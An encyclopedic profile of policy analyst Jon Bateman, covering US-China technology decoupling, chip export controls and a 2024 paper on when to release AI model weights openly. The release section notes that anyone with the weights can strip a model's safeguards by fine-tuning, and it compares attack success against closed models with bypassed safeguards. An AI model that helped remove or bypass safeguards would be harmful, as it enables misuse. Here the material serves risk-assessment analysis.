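# Jon Bateman on open and closed AI models and on separating US and Chinese technology

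## Jon Bateman's career and the policies he writes about

Jon Bateman is an American policy analyst who writes about technology and national security. He is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and co-directs its Technology and International Affairs Program. In 2022 he published a report on technological decoupling, the partial cutting of trade, investment, research and supply ties between the US and Chinese technology sectors. In 2024 he was first author of a paper by 18 experts on when developers should release AI models openly. He has also written about deepfakes and what works against disinformation.

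The decoupling report and the AI paper both deal with the practical problem of who should have access to a powerful technology and who decides. In decoupling, the US government decides, and the technology is often a computer chip. An AI model is a file of numbers, and the company that made it usually decides who can have it.

### From the Pentagon to Carnegie

Bateman spent the first part of his career in the US Department of Defense. According to *Jon Bateman*, a Carnegie Endowment staff biography, he led teams at the Defense Intelligence Agency that assessed Iran's senior leaders, their decision-making, the country's internal stability and its cyber activities. He also worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he developed policies and organizations for military cyber operations. A newer, shorter Carnegie page, also called *Jon Bateman*, lists his position in that office as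 director for cyber strategy.

He then joined the staff of General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking military officer. Bateman was Dunford's first civilian speechwriter and the lead analyst in the chairman's internal think tank. Dunford was chairman from October 1, 2015 to September 30, 2019, according to the Pentagon's Joint History and Research Office (2023), so Bateman worked for him sometime in those four years.

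By October 2020, Bateman was a fellow in Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative, according to Insurance Business' *Why war exclusions need to evolve for cyber insurance to be effective*. *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* (Bateman 2020), his first long paper on cyber insurance, prompted the article. The paper proposed that insurers stop applying their old war and terrorism exclusions to cyber claims and instead write one exclusion for extreme cyber catastrophes, whoever caused them, and a narrower one for cyber losses that arise from physical war.

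Two years later, Bateman (2022) studied an actual war in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*. He concluded, from data he called fragmentary, that Russian cyber attacks had done negligible damage after the first weeks of the invasion and that Russian hackers' intelligence gathering had also brought little military benefit. He was a senior fellow by early 2023, when he discussed the paper in SC Media's *The Russia-Ukraine war has some rethinking the role of offensive cyber operations*. He recalled that Pentagon leaders, often not cyber specialists, had spoken of cyber operations as a global strike capability on a par with a cruise missile, which he thought was overblown.

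Bateman now also teaches at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service and hosts *The World Unpacked*, the Carnegie Endowment's weekly podcast on world affairs. Sophia Besch was still the host when an episode on undersea cables came out in July 2025, so Bateman probably took over after that.

### What Carnegie's technology program does

The program dates from 2017, and the Carnegie Endowment announced Katherine Charlet as its first director that July in *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017). The program now works on AI, the information environment (how people produce, spread and take in information), cybersecurity and biotechnology. Its staff write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* that they chose these areas because they think they are central to world affairs, can be influenced by policy, and have too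 little good independent analysis.

Bateman co-directs the program with Arthur Nelson. They oversee a team of specialists: Scott Singer studies China's AI sector, Anton Leicht studies the political economy of AI, and Alicia Wanless directs the project on the information environment. Besides publishing, the program brings rival parties together for private talks. Corey Hinderstein, a Carnegie vice president, oversees this program and the ones on nuclear policy and on sustainability, climate and geopolitics.

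Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy and states in a notice on its publications that the views in them are the authors' own, so the program's papers are not a guide to Bateman's opinions. For example, *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022), a commentary on the chip rules described below, was written by Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie colleague in the Asia Program, and is evidence only of what Sheehan thought.

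### Models, weights and chips

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download those numbers. Meta released Llama 2 this way in 2023. The developer may still keep the code and training data private, so "open-weight" is more exact than "open-source". With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 from the same year, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service that the developer or a partner runs. The difference matters for policy because a developer can change or shut off a service but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

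Training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The computer repeatedly makes a prediction, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. Many of the calculations don't depend on one another, so a chip that can do thousands at once is far faster than an ordinary processor. A large model is also too big for a single chip, so developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other. Training speed therefore depends on the links between chips as well as the chips themselves.

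In 2022 very few companies could design chips of this class, and the leaders, Nvidia and AMD, were both American. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Nvidia owed part of its lead to software, because programmers had built their AI tools on its CUDA platform and a customer who switched to another company's chips would have had to rebuild them.

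### How the US government restricts technology

An export control forbids selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls discussed in this report. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive US-origin items.

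On its own, the Entity List has a large gap. Sheehan recounts that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei could still buy advanced chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea after the US government listed it. The government then applied the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a company anywhere in the world that uses controlled US technology to make a product must follow US export rules when selling it. Almost every chip factory relies on American tools or software, so the rule let the government stop foreign sales to Huawei too.

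The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in US businesses for risks to national security, including Chinese purchases of American companies, which export controls don't cover. CFIUS is a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury Secretary. It can demand changes to a deal, but only the president can block one outright.

### The rules of October 7, 2022

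Until 2022 the US government mostly tried to keep advanced chips from China's military while letting Chinese companies buy them, but this worked badly. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. CSIS reported that the university kept building leading supercomputers with the newest Xeons, which it got through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties commercial technology firms closely to the armed forces, made it even harder to separate military buyers from commercial ones.

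On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration issued rules requiring a license to sell high-end AI chips to anyone in China, including a US company with a data center there. Officials told sellers to expect a refusal. The rules covered chips that could do at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition excluded chips for stand-alone machines such as game consoles. The foreign direct product rule extended the license requirement to sellers in other countries.

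The rest of the package dealt with ways China might get around the ban. A Chinese company could design its own AI chips and have them made in Taiwan, so the rules barred factories anywhere in the world from using US technology to make such chips for Chinese designers. The company could also use a factory in China, so the rules cut off Chinese factories from American equipment for making advanced chips. The threshold for logic chips, which do calculations, was roughly the 16-nanometer generation (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had only just begun mass production at 14 nanometers, eight years after Intel. Memory chips had separate thresholds. China could also try to build the equipment itself, so the rules restricted the American components that go into it.

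Finally, the rules required "US persons" to get a license before helping Chinese firms make advanced chips. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, anyone living in the United States and US companies. According to Sheehan, leading equipment makers immediately stopped servicing their machines in Chinese factories, many of which need maintenance every couple of days. The restriction also deprived Chinese firms of skills that can't be learned from manuals.

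CSIS described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill", but said it was not yet decoupling. Sheehan was less sure how it would end. He explained that before October 2022, selling China good chips had kept it dependent, because Chinese designers preferred Taiwanese factories and Chinese factories preferred foreign tools. The weaker domestic suppliers therefore never got the demanding customers they needed to improve. The ban would push Chinese companies to work with each other. The administration was betting that losing components and foreign expertise would hurt China more than this cooperation helped it. Sheehan expected devastating effects for one to three years, and alternative suppliers within four to ten, partly because foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. In an earlier case, the US share of the world satellite market fell from 73 percent in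 1995 to 25 percent a decade later, after Washington restricted satellite exports.

The equipment ban also had a more immediate weakness. Unlike the chip ban, it did not apply to foreign companies' products, so it depended on the cooperation of Dutch and Japanese equipment makers or their governments.

### What has changed since

Within weeks, Nvidia began selling China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with links slow enough to stay just under the limit. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and adopted a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 organizations to the Entity List.

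The most ambitious step came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted all countries into tiers with different license requirements. It also introduced a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations, and for the next year and a half companies could not be certain which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

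Policy on direct sales to China tightened and then loosened over the same period. In April 2025 the administration required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, but in July it reversed course. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default.

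In 2026 attention shifted to Chinese companies that use American chips outside China. On May 31 BIS confirmed that a license is required to sell the most advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Whether this closed a loophole or restated existing law is in dispute. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, but Trump officials denied there had been a gap.

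A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it, for example by renting time on one in a Malaysian data center and training its model over the internet. BIS issued a rule against this in mid-November 2026, saying it was meant to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Unusually, the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

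The rule took effect on November 19. A seller now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because linked data centers count as one. Operators that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

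The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers that have a US parent. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sales to foreign data centers would face much closer scrutiny as a result. Parts of the rule may change, since BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster's lawyers, who advise companies on such rules, also think several of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier data center deals could be challenged.

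The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. US export law therefore no longer has a separate category for AI model weights, open or closed, though its controls on the chips used to produce them reach further than ever.

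## How far to separate US and Chinese technology

In *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, published six months before the October 2022 chip rules, Bateman (2022) asked where the United States should stop cutting its technology ties with China. Bateman uses "decoupling" to mean the marginal loosening of ties that had been going on for several years, though a few people use it to mean a complete separation of the two technology sectors. The ties include finished products and the components, data, know-how, workers and money that go into making them.

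Technology ties between the two countries had already loosened considerably. The number of China-based entries on the Entity List quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, from 130 to 532. Chinese investors sent CFIUS 60 notices of planned deals in 2017 and only 17 in 2020. Tougher reviews were probably just one reason for that drop, since Chinese direct investment in the United States fell across the board in those years. Bateman complained that the government kept adding restrictions without deciding what relationship it ultimately wanted with China. Officials could legally restrict almost any technology by invoking "national security" or "the public interest", and they had so far used only a small part of these powers.

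### Restrictionists, cooperationists and centrists

Bateman sorts American opinion into three camps, a scheme he admits is crude. Restrictionists think technology ties favor China, which gains lasting strategic advantages while Americans get cheaper goods. They want to cut these ties deeply and soon, before China becomes dominant. Senator Tom Cotton, for example, proposed a "research blockade". Cooperationists think the United States benefits from open trade and research and that officials exaggerate the threat. They include chipmakers that depend on Chinese sales, internet pioneers, and progressives such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who worries that confrontation feeds militarism and bigotry. Centrists accept some decoupling but want it to be selective and coordinated with allies. Their slogan is "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few sensitive technologies and few controls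 on the rest.

The main fear among restrictionists is complacency, among cooperationists it is overreaction, and among centrists it is that the government can't strike a balance. Bateman is a centrist, and this last fear is a problem for his own proposal.

### Bateman's case for restraint

Bateman argues that the US government should keep its options open, because technology ties with China have both benefits and drawbacks, and nobody can reliably predict how AI will change the economy or what China's leaders will want in a few decades. A restrictionist can reply that waiting also closes options. The government can lift an export ban later, but it can't take back a manufacturing technique once a Chinese company has learned it. Bateman partly accepts this and wants fast action where China is close to a lasting advantage, but he thinks such cases are rare. He also doubts that bans are easy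 to lift, because politicians who lift one look weak on China.

Bateman also argues that the United States has far more influence over its own technological strength than over China's, so it should put its main effort into what he calls "offensive" measures, such as research funding and education. These would help whether the two countries separated or traded freely, and many would be worth having even if China didn't exist. His claim about influence is hard to dispute in general, but it is weaker for advanced chips, where China depended heavily on American suppliers. The strategy is also politically difficult, because a president can impose most restrictions alone but large investments need Congress. Bateman himself writes that US leaders struggle "to do anything big at home". Congress did pass the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, a few months after his report. Still,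 the United States could easily end up with the restrictions but not the investment.

Because research and education take years to produce results, Bateman would use a few narrow "defensive" measures, such as export controls, to gain time. But China gains the same time. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the tighter chip rules of October 2023, describes Washington as betting that time is on its side while China hurries to replace American technology. Bateman's narrower approach involves the same bet, because it works only if the United States uses the time better than China does.

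Bateman wants few restrictions because they also do damage. They reduce the sales that pay for American companies' research, discourage harmless activity, and sometimes don't affect the threat at all. In July 2020 the Justice Department announced the indictment of six Chinese researchers for hiding ties to China's military. More than a thousand other Chinese researchers reportedly left the country, to the surprise of US officials, and the department later dropped the charges against five of the six. Probably the best objection to Bateman's approach is that narrow restrictions may often be less effective than broad ones, because a rule that covers the whole country is harder to evade. The Obama administration's ban on Intel sales to military buyers, for example, was narrow and failed.

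Finally, he warns that broad restrictions could start a process that Washington can't control. Companies that expect more bans pull out early, and China retaliates, which leads to calls for more bans. In 2020 the Trump administration ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. Less than a year later Beijing pressed the ride-hailing company DiDi to leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing data security much as Washington had. Several senators then used the episode to argue for removing all Chinese companies from American exchanges sooner. The Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.-China Relations* explains that China might react strongly because being shut out of such important industries threatens its leaders' legitimacy and security as well as economic growth.

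Jordan Schneider, a China analyst at the Rhodium Group, took roughly the opposing view, that American restraint would have gained little in return. In an interview with Bluhm (2022), in *Biden's hugely consequential high-tech export ban on China, explained by an expert*, he said the Biden administration had spent two years proposing cooperation on climate and health, and Beijing had not been interested. A self-reliant technology sector was already central to President Xi Jinping's plans.

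### Which technologies to restrict

Bateman distinguishes nine purposes that a restriction might serve. Five concern national security: keeping a military edge, limiting espionage, preventing sabotage in a crisis, limiting influence operations, and denying support for repression. The two economic purposes are countering unfair trade practices and intellectual property theft, and competing in strategic industries. US leaders also use restrictions to gain general bargaining power over China and to shape opinion at home. For each purpose, he proposes a dividing line between technologies that warrant controls and those that don't.

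In his chapter on strategic industries, Bateman argues that China could win some industries even if it stopped every unfair practice, because it has the most science and engineering graduates in the world and the second-largest research budget. The United States could lose its lead in several industries and still thrive. The serious danger, in his view, is an industry that China dominates so thoroughly that American companies can't get back in. He would therefore restrict a technology on economic grounds only to hold off looming Chinese dominance while American investments take effect.

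He suggests finding such cases by rating technologies on their economic value, defensibility and urgency. Economic value includes effects on other industries. Defensibility is how long network effects or the high cost of entry could protect a leader's position. Urgency is whether China could lock in a dominant position within five to ten years.

5G telecoms equipment rates highly on all three. Many other industries build on it, and a country that buys a network keeps it for many years. Countries were also buying at about the same time, so Huawei had a chance to establish itself across much of the world. The US government restricted Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, and urged other countries not to buy from them. Several major countries avoided both companies, which helped European suppliers and gave an open 5G design called O-RAN time to develop. Bateman judged the campaign reasonably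 successful.

Smartphones sell in huge numbers, but their market shares shift gradually and no country is about to shut the others out of the market. Bateman therefore opposed putting Honor, a phone maker spun off from Huawei, on the Entity List. He reached a similar conclusion about AI software, because published research and easy copying would keep any lead short. He made exceptions for the chips that AI runs on and for the small pool of top researchers, whom he wanted to attract to the United States.

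Chips fit the test less well. They are extremely valuable and hard to make, but by Bateman's account China was still about a decade behind in key areas, so it was not close to dominance. He supported controls anyway, but only on the most advanced technology. He approved of US pressure on the Netherlands to withhold from China the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that would help it make 5- and 7-nanometer chips. He also approved of letting American companies sell Huawei ordinary chips for cars, since such sales preserve market share and pay for research. His reasoning is closer to protecting an American lead than to preventing Chinese dominance, and the Biden administration soon took the idea of protecting a lead much further.

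Bateman used a different test for each of the other purposes. For the military edge, he asked whether a technology could defeat a specific US defense plan, such as one for resupplying Taiwan. Swarms of cheap drones might do so by overwhelming aircraft carriers, so he tentatively suggested considering controls on the hardware that lets them coordinate. He was tentative because China makes most of its own drone parts and much of the software comes from open research.

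For influence operations, the threshold is whether China could swing a federal election or seriously reduce public confidence in elections or pandemic measures. Bateman saw no public evidence that TikTok gave China that power. He thought competition from TikTok might push American platforms to behave better, and he recommended leaving it under Chinese ownership until the government had studied the matter properly. This standard is demanding, because proof that an app had swung an election would come too late to prevent it.

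### The argument over the October 2022 rules

The value of a technological lead depends partly on when AI will matter in war. Bateman argued that AI would not decide a conflict over Taiwan in the next few years, and that it would probably take many years or even decades to become a key factor in the military balance. In such a long competition, he thought, briefly delaying China isn't worth lasting damage to American industry. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired a national commission on AI and security, disagreed, writing "I'll take the other side of that bet" in the foreword to Bateman's report.

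Schmidt gave no argument there for a shorter timeline, but the timeline matters. If AI becomes militarily decisive within a decade, a delay of three or four years could justify large sacrifices. Bateman wrote seven months before ChatGPT came out, and the speed of AI progress since then supports Schmidt's shorter timeline, although a military with better models won't necessarily win more battles.

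Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued for a larger lead in a September 2022 speech. He said the United States had until then used a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead, and should now keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* quotes "sliding scale" to explain the change in strategy. Schneider told Bluhm that Sullivan wanted a larger lead because he saw these technologies as "force multipliers" that would affect both economic and military power. If better chips lead to better AI, and better AI speeds up work in many other fields, a fixed lead of two generations may become a much larger or smaller advantage than it sounds.

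The chip rules followed three weeks later. Bateman responded in *Foreign Policy* with "Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China", writing that restrictionists had "won the strategy debate inside the Biden administration" and that centrists had lost. He thought the economic damage to China would be far out of proportion to the military and intelligence concerns that officials cited, and that Washington had consulted its allies and the industry too little. He also thought the mindset behind the rules "all but guarantees a continued march toward broad-based technological decoupling". *US waging ‘unilateral’ economic and tech war to halt China’s rise*, a Geopolitical Economy article strongly critical of US policy, quotes his piece at length.

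The rules as written were fairly close to Bateman's own report. Both singled out advanced chips and left ordinary ones alone, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the policy as "small yard, high fence", the centrists' slogan. But Bateman had written about 5- and 7-nanometer chips, and the rules' 16-nanometer threshold covered a process that SMIC was already using. The larger difference was that Bateman had the limited aim of preventing Chinese dominance, while the rules were meant to keep the largest possible lead, which gives officials no obvious point at which to stop.

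Bateman had noticed a similar change earlier, in supercomputing. The US government had first put Chinese military organizations on the Entity List, then extended the restrictions to nearly the whole field, although supercomputers are also used for weather forecasting and medical research. In effect, it had moved from opposing military supercomputing to opposing Chinese supercomputing in general, without saying so. The October rules went further by blocking products made abroad with US technology from use in supercomputers in China, as Lawfare explains.

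A Carnegie Endowment study (2026) describes the Biden administration more favorably than Bateman does. It describes officials who tried to combine hard competition over technology with restraint, under the motto "Competition, not conflict". This doesn't really refute Bateman. Officials may well have wanted restraint, but he was worried about where their policy would lead.

### What has happened since

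Bateman was most clearly right about retaliation. In 2022 China was mostly answering American measures with similar ones. He warned that it could go further, for example by restricting rare earth metals, which many important technologies need and which China nearly monopolizes. China has since restricted them. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* concludes that Chinese licensing of rare earths and other minerals has turned export controls into a "two-way leverage contest". Liu (2025) writes in *China's Long Economic War* that China has given up its earlier restraint and is ready to use its hold on supply chains as a weapon.

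One episode in 2025 looked like the start of the spiral Bateman described. In late September BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced much wider rare earth controls, and President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of October the two governments agreed to a truce and suspended these measures. Bateman had noted that each side's ability to badly hurt the other would probably deter both to some degree. Some of China's retaliation is also weak evidence for his argument, because the rare earth controls it introduced in April 2025 were a response to Trump's tariffs, not to restrictions on technology.

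Bateman was less accurate about American politics. He had called restrictions "a one-way ratchet", easy to impose and hard to lift. The range of restricted technologies did grow, and Asia Society finds that it now includes whole supply chains in areas such as biotech and green technology. But the Trump administration also loosened important rules before tightening controls again in 2026. It allowed sales of H200 chips to China for a share of the proceeds, which is hard to reconcile with Bateman's claim in 2022 that Washington would slow China's rise "at any price".

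The evidence on Chinese chipmaking is mixed. Schneider predicted that the October 2022 rules would freeze Chinese factories at their existing level. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, so the freeze was not complete. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Cold War export controls, says that Huawei "adapted and roared back, arguably stronger" after the first Trump administration's restrictions on it, which people had called a lethal blow. But those restrictions came before the October 2022 rules, and one company's recovery doesn't show how far Chinese chipmaking would have advanced without any controls. Sheehan expected alternative suppliers to appear within four to ten years, a period that has only just begun.

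Access to computing power is even harder to interpret, because the controls had so many gaps. CSIS lists smuggling among the main weaknesses of the 2022 rules. Besides using weakened chips and foreign data centers, Chinese companies could legally buy "massive volumes" of high-bandwidth memory until December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. China has never faced a complete chip ban, so its strong open-weight AI models don't prove that one can't work. But the US government has spent four years closing gaps and finding new ones, which fits Bateman's warning that controls are difficult to design and enforce.

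He had also warned that chip controls would be futile without other countries' help. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment restrictions in 2023, after the United States had acted alone. This supports Sullivan's approach, since moving first did not drive them away. But cooperation has remained difficult. Rhodium Group's *Running Target* describes rising US frustration over key allies' limited readiness to restrict exports. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that CoCom, the group that coordinated Western controls on the Soviet bloc, suffered from mistrust and violations even under highly favorable conditions.

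Allies may find it easier to cooperate on reducing their own dependence on China. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations reports in *Foreign Affairs* that Vice President JD Vance met ministers from more than 50 countries in early 2026 to try to break China's hold on rare earths. Bateman had urged US leaders in 2022 to address such vulnerabilities over time, but China had already begun to exploit them by the time of the meeting.

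## When AI models should be openly released

Export controls on chips can slow a company that wants to train a strong model, but they don't stop anyone from downloading one that another company has already trained. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* when developers should publish a model's weights.

### The Bellagio meeting

In late April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment brought AI experts to the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy for several days of discussion. The debate over open models had at times become a fight between two entrenched camps. One expected open models to speed up innovation and reduce the power of a few large companies. The other feared they would help criminals and hostile states, and make humans more likely to lose control of AI.

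Eighteen people, none from a Chinese AI company, signed the resulting paper, published that July. They included Deep Ganguli of Anthropic and Nicklas Berild Lundblad of Google DeepMind, whose companies keep their strongest models closed, and Polina Zvyagina of Meta, which was publishing the weights of its own. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains them, also signed.

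Bateman's name comes first, but the text is a joint one, and the signatories state that it commits neither them nor their employers to anything. It is no better a guide to Bateman's personal opinions than to Zvyagina's or Ganguli's. They described seven points of "emerging consensus":

1. Open and closed models both have legitimate roles, but some models, especially future ones, may need a more restricted release.
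2. Openness is a spectrum, and publishing the weights is only one part of it.
3. Publishing the weights tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do, though not always equally.
4. Release decisions should depend on marginal risks and marginal benefits, and more capable models need more thorough testing.
5. There is no compelling evidence so far that a major AI company has released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have.
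6. Release decisions are partly value judgments, so developers should make them consistently and explain them.
7. Open models are different from open-source software.

### Openness as a spectrum

A developer can publish a model's weights, code, training data and documentation, or any combination of these, and can decide separately who gets each one and when. Whether a model counts as open therefore depends on what people want to do with it. A researcher checking the training data for bias needs access to it, while a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers needs the weights. In an example from Bateman and colleagues, a closed model from a transparently run nonprofit that gives free help to users in poor countries might do more to widen access than an open-weight model that works badly outside English.

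The comparison with open-source software is misleading for similar reasons. An open-source license allows nearly any use, but many open models come with restrictions. Programmers can also read source code and work out what it does, which nobody can yet do fully with a model's weights.

The weights still deserve special attention because publishing them is irreversible. Anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples). License terms are a weak defense. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the license prohibited it. It also cites research showing that users can weaken a model's safety training by accident.

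### How to measure marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no marginal risk if people can easily find the same instructions with a search engine. The signatories suggest search results as one possible baseline but don't settle which baseline a developer should use, and that choice can determine whether a release appears to add much risk.

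Suppose a company worries that criminals will use its new model to break into computers. It gives volunteers 100 practice attacks, and they complete 50 using the model. These numbers are invented.

| Baseline | Attacks completed with it | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 10 | 40 |
| Best existing open-weight model | 40 | 10 |
| Best closed model, safeguards working | 20 | 30 |
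| Best closed model, safeguards bypassed | 60 | none |

The release looks dangerous compared with a search engine but fairly harmless compared with the open models already available. Whether it looks dangerous compared with closed models depends on how well their providers block misuse, which outsiders know little about. Bateman and colleagues describe providers' monitoring as immature, uneven and opaque, and say it is hard to tell how often closed models are safer in practice.

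Comparing each model only with the last open one can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Four releases in a row could each add just 10 attacks and pass the test, yet together raise the volunteers' total from 10 to 50. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in a particular year. It should use the same baseline for benefits, because it can't fairly claim that its model adds little risk when similar ones exist and then count everything useful the model does as new.

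### Precautionary friction

Where the marginal risk might be high, the signatories recommend "precautionary friction", meaning extra steps before full release. One such step is staged release, in which the developer keeps the model to itself at first, then opens it gradually. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text model GPT-2, publishing larger versions between February and November. Another is structured access, in which chosen outsiders can use the model in limited ways for a specific purpose, such as safety testing.

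The delay helps only if testers learn something during it. Testers who only type questions into a model are largely testing its safeguards, which a criminal with the weights would remove, so some testers need to fine-tune the model as an attacker would before an open release. Even then, they may miss something that thousands of users discover later, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

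The signatories wanted this friction for many frontier models, although they had found no clear mistakes among major companies' past releases. They called that finding "tentative at best", because nobody had a good way to assess a model's overall impact. The finding also excluded small models, some of which people build specifically to cause harm. Developers usually can't see what others do with downloaded weights, so some harm may have gone undetected. Özcan and colleagues go further and warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. Their warning is too strong for older models, because wide use without a catastrophe is some evidence that those models are safe. It is weak evidence that more capable models are safe.

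### Thresholds and who decides

The second half of the paper lists 17 open questions. Four are about the benefits and risks of open release, four about getting better evidence, three about risk thresholds and safeguards, three about decisions within countries, and three about international governance.

A risk threshold is a level of capability or danger at which a developer is supposed to act, for instance by keeping a model closed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds. According to Bateman and colleagues, the first thresholds had already raised the status of safety testing inside companies and given the British and South Korean governments a concrete starting point for negotiations. But companies had written them in abstract terms, and it wasn't clear who would enforce them when money was at stake.

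Thresholds can be numbers or descriptions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) for the computation used in training. Developers can check in advance whether a model will exceed this number, but a small model trained for a dangerous purpose may be riskier than a large general one. A verbal description such as "paradigm-shifting" adapts better to new technology but leaves companies more room to interpret it in their own favor. The signatories suggested exploring tiers that combine several measures.

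They were also undecided about who should set the rules. Companies understand the technology and can act fast, but competition may make them short-sighted. Governments have a duty to the public but are often slow and open to capture by special interests. The paper suggests mixing the two, with independent foundations setting release standards, insurers putting pressure on risky developers, and the law protecting employees who report dangers.

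### What the consensus leaves undecided

The signatories could agree partly because they didn't have to say which models need restrictions. Someone who thinks no current model needs them and someone who thinks several do could both accept the first point. The agreement rules out always publishing weights and never publishing them, and it establishes that developers should compare a release with some baseline. But if two companies get the same test results and accept different levels of risk, the paper offers no way to choose between their risk limits.

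A week after it came out, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published its own report on open weights. The agency also used marginal risk but reached a firmer conclusion about current policy. It found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended that the government collect more and be ready to act. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, start from the opposite presumption. They propose tiers of access in which developers open a model only once there is credible evidence that they can control the risks.

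These proposals differ mainly on who bears the burden of proof when evidence is limited. The Commerce Department's agency put it on those who want restrictions, while Özcan and colleagues put it on the developer. The Bellagio signatories were close to the agency on existing models and closer to Özcan and colleagues on future frontier models.

Voluntary agreement also had little visible effect on some releases. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

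### The rise of Chinese open-weight models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could match American rivals at reasoning, according to CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. By December, Chinese models seemed to have caught up with or even passed their global counterparts, especially in the open-weight category, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later.

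In 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, reportedly the first open model to beat closed rivals on a major coding benchmark. Chan writes in *Why Washington Fears China's Open-Source AI* that Chinese companies now overwhelmingly dominate open models.

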